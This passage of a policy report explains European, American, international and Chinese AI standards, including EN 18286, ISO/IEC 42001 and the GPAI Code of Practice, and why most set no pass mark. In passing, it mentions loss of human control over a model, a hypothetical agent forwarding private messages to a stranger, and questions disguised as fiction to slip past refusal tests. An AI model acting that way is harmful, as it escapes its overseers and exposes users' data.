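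The Commission's objection to conflict-of-interest rules is sound, but it does not apply to disclosure, because an engineer from an AI company could still take part if the public knew who employed her. Publishing minutes might make some experts more guarded, and could reduce sales of the standard if the minutes reproduced much of its text. Publishing a list of affiliations would take little time or money, and would let outsiders check whether large technology companies dominate the committee.

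## What the new general AI standards require

EN 18286, the quality management standard that gained legal effect in October 2026, applies to both a program that ranks job applicants and a camera that detects falls in a care home. Standards for aircraft, cars and medical devices cover products whose makers broadly agree on what counts as an accident. A general AI standard has to suit makers who share little except their technology, so it is much harder to write a limit that all of them should meet.

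Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants. A standard can set requirements for the company, such as putting someone in charge of investigating complaints. It can set requirements for the program, such as logging every ranking. Or it can specify how to test the program, for instance by defining how to calculate the share of suitable applicants the program rejects. The main cross-sector standards divide as follows.

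| What the standard governs | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 | How well any one program must work |
| The product | European drafts on logging and human oversight | How often its answers may be wrong |
| The test method | ISO/IEC 24029-3 on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 23282 on language-processing systems | Which result is good enough |

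Test methods get the least attention from buyers. According to ETUC, ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes how to use statistics to assess robustness, which is how well a network performs on disturbed or unusual inputs. For example, a tester who follows it might report that a network's error rate rises from 4 to 9 percent when images are blurred, but someone else has to decide whether 9 percent is acceptable.

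### ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It governs how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties and reviews its work. Its first three clauses give the scope, references and definitions, and the other seven contain the requirements.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | Example for the ranking program |
|---|---|---|
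| 4. Context | Decide which activities the system covers and whose interests matter | Include applicants as well as employers |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Name a director who answers for the program |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, and set objectives | Set a target for suitable applicants found |
| 7. Support | Provide staff, skills and documents | Train engineers in employment law |
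| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Reassess the program before selling it in a new country |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure, audit and review the system | Compare results with the target every quarter |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes | Find out why the program missed the target |

An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. The organisation chooses the controls it needs and has to justify leaving any out.

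To certify a company, an outside auditor reads its documents, interviews staff and samples its records, but does not have to run the ranking program on a set of applications. One company could aim to find 95 percent of suitable applicants and another 70 percent, and both could earn the certificate if they measured their results and acted on shortfalls. The certificate covers only the activities the company included, so a buyer should check that the ranking program is among them.

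A certificate is still useful to the buyer as evidence that somebody is responsible for the program, that the company has considered its effects on applicants, and that a complaint should lead to an investigation, but it does not include an error rate for any product.

CEN and CENELEC have been considering whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but ETUC reports that they do not intend it to serve as a harmonised standard under the AI Act. EN 18286 has that role.

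### What EN 18286 adds

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for public comment, defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also includes meeting customers' expectations. A ranking program that satisfied employers but broke the law would have poor quality under the European definition.

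Under the draft, the company first lists the legal requirements for each of its AI systems, then chooses a way to comply with each of the Act's requirements on the product. It can use a cited standard, a specification adopted by the Commission, some other standard or a method of its own. It has to justify either of the last two with objective evidence. The draft gives the example of a maker of fall detectors that develops its own method from a detailed risk assessment. Until the Commission cites more standards, every company will be in a similar position on data, accuracy and human oversight.

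The company must also write complete, unambiguous requirements for each system, and it must be possible to verify or validate them. This is feasible for a thermostat, but nobody can write down the correct ranking for every possible set of job applications. For the ranking program, "complete" can therefore only mean that the list covers every legal requirement. The company might require the program to find at least 90 percent of suitable applicants in an agreed test set. A tester can check that, but it does not determine the right answer for any particular applicant.

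The draft requires test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, but the company chooses them, including any threshold such as 90 percent. The fixed numbers in the draft are deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days if critical infrastructure is involved, ten days after a death and 15 days in other cases.

Like the FDA's change plans for medical devices, the draft lets a company describe future updates in advance, set limits for testing them and assess their combined effect. The FDA has to authorise a change plan, but the AI Act lets makers of most listed high-risk systems, including recruitment software, assess their own conformity. The same company can therefore set the limit, run the test and declare that the program passed.

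The legal benefit of EN 18286 is also narrower than its title suggests. In its request for the standards, the European Commission explains that an AI system that meets cited standards is presumed to conform to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that those standards cover. Those articles deal with the product, including its risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, while EN 18286 covers the company's quality system under Article 17. A company that follows EN 18286 fully must still show by other means that its program is accurate enough.

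### Why quality management came first

The drafters could reuse a lot of existing text. They adapted the clauses on leadership, policy and objectives from ISO/IEC 42001 and copied its rules for documenting failures to meet requirements. They could also leave the hardest technical questions to other drafts. The October 2025 text refers the company to one unfinished standard for risk management and another for testing accuracy.

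Scheduling also affected the order. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, noted that EN 18286 reached public enquiry before an international standard on logging, which already had consensus but was waiting a few weeks for its ballot.

Even this comparatively easy standard failed its first vote. The working group had backed the draft unanimously, but in the enquiry that closed in January 2026, too few national bodies voted for it, and it also fell short in the vote weighted by population. ETUC reports that the draft received 1,288 comments and that the committee set aside five days in March for objections to the proposed answers. Only drafts that passed the enquiry could skip the final vote, so the revised text needed another vote. CEN-CENELEC announced the standard's approval in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) and expected the Commission to cite it later in the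 year.

CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), dated 30 July, called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, but companies that adopted it then did not yet gain a presumption of conformity. That depended on Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cited the standard and appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Commission announced the citation five days later.

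### Who sets the limits in the other drafts

The remaining drafts deal with the product more directly. None of their published descriptions includes a general pass mark for accuracy, bias or risk.

| Subject | Stage in 2026 | Who decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Public comment in Germany until 11 November | The maker must set criteria for acceptable risk |
| Data quality | Committee aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June | The draft defines measures, and its scope gives no minimum |
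| Bias | Same target date | The draft defines measures, and its scope gives no maximum |
| Accuracy and robustness | Accuracy became a separate draft by August | The maker sets test limits under EN 18286 |
| Human oversight | Public comment in Germany until 7 October | The Act requires a suitable design but no minimum rate of catching errors |
| Logging | Sent for enquiry on 28 May | The draft requires automatic records, in detail that depends on the possible harm |
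| Cybersecurity | Sent for enquiry in May | The Act requires protection appropriate to the risk |

The risk management draft from CEN-CENELEC requires the maker to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify acceptable levels. The process resembles the hazard analysis for the infusion pump. At the end, the maker judges whether the remaining risks, separately and together, meet its criteria. If it writes the criteria down before testing, it can't quietly lower them after a bad result.

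The method comes from product safety, and the draft extends it to fundamental rights. A maker of fall detectors can estimate how many broken hips its device will fail to report. It is much harder to rate the severity of an unfair job rejection or to say how many would be acceptable. An annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights but leaves the decision to the maker.

Bias shows why a committee might hesitate to set a limit itself. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 400 of the men and 200 of the women are suitable. In each group, a screening program puts forward 90 percent of the suitable applicants and 10 percent of the unsuitable ones.

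| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants put forward | 360 | 180 |
| Unsuitable applicants put forward | 60 | 80 |
| Total put forward | 420 | 260 |
| Share of all applicants put forward | 42% | 26% |

The program passes a test of equal error rates because it makes errors at the same rate for both groups, but it fails a test based on the share of applicants put forward. Under an American rule of thumb from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign, and here the ratio is 62 percent. To reach four-fifths without rejecting more men, the program would have to put forward 336 women, 76 more than it does now. Only 20 suitable women remain, so at least 56 of the extra women would be unsuitable, and the error rates would no longer match.

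The figures of 400 and 200 may reflect discrimination, for example if the company judged suitability by whom employers had hired in the past. A committee that picked one measure would be deciding what fairness in recruitment means. According to ETUC, the bias draft is also limited to bias that the maker or user did not intend.

Accuracy is closer to an ordinary engineering measurement, but its draft has fallen behind. In February 2026, the working group was about to submit a draft covering both accuracy and robustness to the Commission. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry from an EU-funded programme that supports standards experts, now lists that part of the series as covering transparency. Accuracy has moved to a new Part 4, which the German standards body DIN registered as a project only on 4 August, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*.

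CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), comes closest to specifying what the product must do. It requires an AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including those that suggest a new danger or a substantial change. The maker bases the level of detail in the records on the harm that could occur. If a harm would be irreversible, for example, the logs must last until someone can identify it and trace its cause. An assessor can check this by examining the product. The logs would also provide the evidence later standards need to set sensible limits on errors.

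A standard could conceivably set a limit on results for human oversight. For example, a tester could insert 100 wrong rankings into a recruiter's work and count how many the recruiter corrected. The Act requires a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system. Such a design is necessary, but it does not show that a busy recruiter will do these things.

### What companies expected

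Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations for *European AI Standards* (2025), before any of the Act's standards had appeared. The interviewees worried that they would have too little time to apply the standards, and that small firms would struggle with the cost and have less influence on the drafting than large ones. The later delay to the Act's high-risk rules partly addressed the concern about time.

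These expectations come from a small group with an interest in lighter duties, and they can't show whether the standards will make AI safer. The concern about cost is plausible, though, and letting makers set their own limits could add to the cost. A large company can pay statisticians and lawyers to choose and defend a limit, but a company with ten employees might prefer a published figure, even a strict one, because it would at least know when it had done enough.

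### Models without a fixed purpose

Every test in EN 18286 starts from the system's intended purpose. The maker of the ranking program knows it will rank applicants and can collect applications to test it on. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can rank applicants, write software, discuss an illness or plan a holiday. Its maker can't list all the uses, let alone describe a correct answer for each.

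A company that builds a recruitment program on a general-purpose model can define the finished program's purpose and test the program against it. The draft of EN 18286 also requires the company to control supplied components through its own quality system. That is difficult if a much larger supplier will not reveal how it trained the model or when it will next change it. The supplier also has duties under the AI Act. The Commission has not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, so it relies on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

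The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold determines which makers have extra duties but doesn't set a required level of safety.

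A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for managing its model's risks. It has to consider at least four: loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tests the model for each, compares the results with risk levels it sets itself, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards or hold back the model. It also reports its reasoning and any serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

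The Code also sets detailed rules for how a company organises its risk management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, under which a company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power, and it must promote a healthy risk culture. The study concentrates on how to divide the four responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and supplies a checklist. Other dangerous industries also separate the people who run a risk from those who check it, but this separation can't establish whether a particular model would help someone build a weapon.

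Following the Code gives no presumption of conformity, which is reasonable while companies set the main limits themselves. If the Commission had to presume that a company's own definition of acceptable risk was adequate, it would have to show that each definition was inadequate before rejecting it.

### Evaluation standards in the United States and at ISO

NIST, the American standards agency, has moved from general advice towards measurement methods. Its 2024 *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* adapts the agency's voluntary risk framework to models that produce text and images, and like the framework, it sets no thresholds that a system must meet.

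In January 2026 NIST released a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, in which a computer gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. The draft covers how to choose a test that suits the question, run it consistently, and report the result with its uncertainty. These steps matter because small choices can change a score. A model allowed ten attempts per task usually scores higher than the same model allowed one, so a score is hard to interpret unless the tester reports the number of attempts.

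The agency began an initiative on standards for AI agents the following month. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by using other software, for example by reading email and booking travel. A tester can't judge an agent only by its final answer, since it might book the right flight and also forward private messages to a stranger. The early work concerns security, identity and how agents connect to other systems. Engineers can write specifications for these areas because they can define which accounts an agent may use, even if they can't list everything it might do with them.

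ISO and the IEC have approved a project on evaluating large language models, ISO/IEC 26200. According to ETUC's summary of the plan, the standard would cover testing methods, performance criteria, treatment of bias, risk management and security, for uses from health care to finance. A standard this broad is more likely to give general advice than precise tests. A narrower proposal, ISO/IEC 26582, would set requirements for assessing whether an AI system gives correct results. In the spring of 2026, members were still voting on whether to start it.

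### China's numerical limits

In early 2024 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which later became the basis of a national standard. The 2024 document contains the kind of figures that the European drafts lack.

| Subject | Limit in the 2024 document |
|---|---|
| Manual check of training data | At least 96% of a sample of 4,000 or more items must be acceptable |
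| Answers to test questions | At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | It must refuse at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | It may refuse no more than 5% |

The last two limits work well together, because a company that made its model refuse everything would easily pass the third but fail the fourth.

The figures are precise, but they only measure what the questions cover. The company compiles its own bank of at least 2,000 questions in categories the document prescribes. A model could refuse 95 percent of the plainly worded questions but answer the same ones when a user disguised them as fiction. The categories include discrimination and other harms, but also content that conflicts with "core socialist values", so a high score partly measures compliance with political censorship. It doesn't show that the model is safe in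 the sense an aircraft engineer would mean.

China's standard nevertheless shows that a committee can set numerical limits for a general-purpose model once an authority has decided which answers are unacceptable, though it does not show that the limits are good ones.

### Diligence without a pass mark

Critics of process rules can point to the ranking program. Suppose its maker decides that finding 70 percent of suitable applicants is enough, tests the program carefully, meets that target and keeps perfect records. The maker has done much of what EN 18286 requires, but three in ten suitable applicants never reach a human recruiter. An assessor could confirm that the maker was diligent without learning whether 70 percent was acceptable.

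Standards writers can reply that they have no valid number to use instead. One figure could hardly suit both recruitment software and fall detectors, and in the bias example a plausible limit on one measure would have made another worse. Makers would also train their models to pass the prescribed test, as they could with a fixed bank of questions, so a bad limit might do more harm than having no limit.

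This reply is convincing for a standard that covers every sector, but it treats two problems as one. Engineers may not know how to measure a harm, or nobody with authority may have decided how much of it to tolerate. Aviation regulators set a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, although no tester can confirm that software meets it, and designers responded with backup systems. Legislators or equality authorities would have to decide which measure of bias should count in recruitment, because more research on fairness will not settle that question. An engineering committee is right to be reluctant to decide it for them.

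For fall detectors, both problems look manageable. Testers can stage falls with volunteers of different builds, in good and bad light, and count how many the device misses. A committee for that product could set a minimum detection rate and raise it as devices improved. Both problems are much harder for general-purpose models. A test covers a small sample of their uses, its questions may leak into the training data, and customers find new uses after release. A single safety score for such a model would suggest much more certainty than the tests could support.

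A standard that sets no pass mark can still prescribe how makers measure and report results. The Act already requires makers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. But if each maker chooses its own measure and test set, an employer can't compare two ranking programs that are both declared 90 percent accurate. One figure might be the share of suitable applicants found, and the other the share of all decisions that were correct. If only one applicant in ten is suitable, a program that rejects everyone scores 90 percent on the second measure and zero on the first. A shared method that required makers to report results for each group and the number of applicants tested would expose that program, and nobody would have to agree on a pass mark. The accuracy standard would be the natural place for this method.
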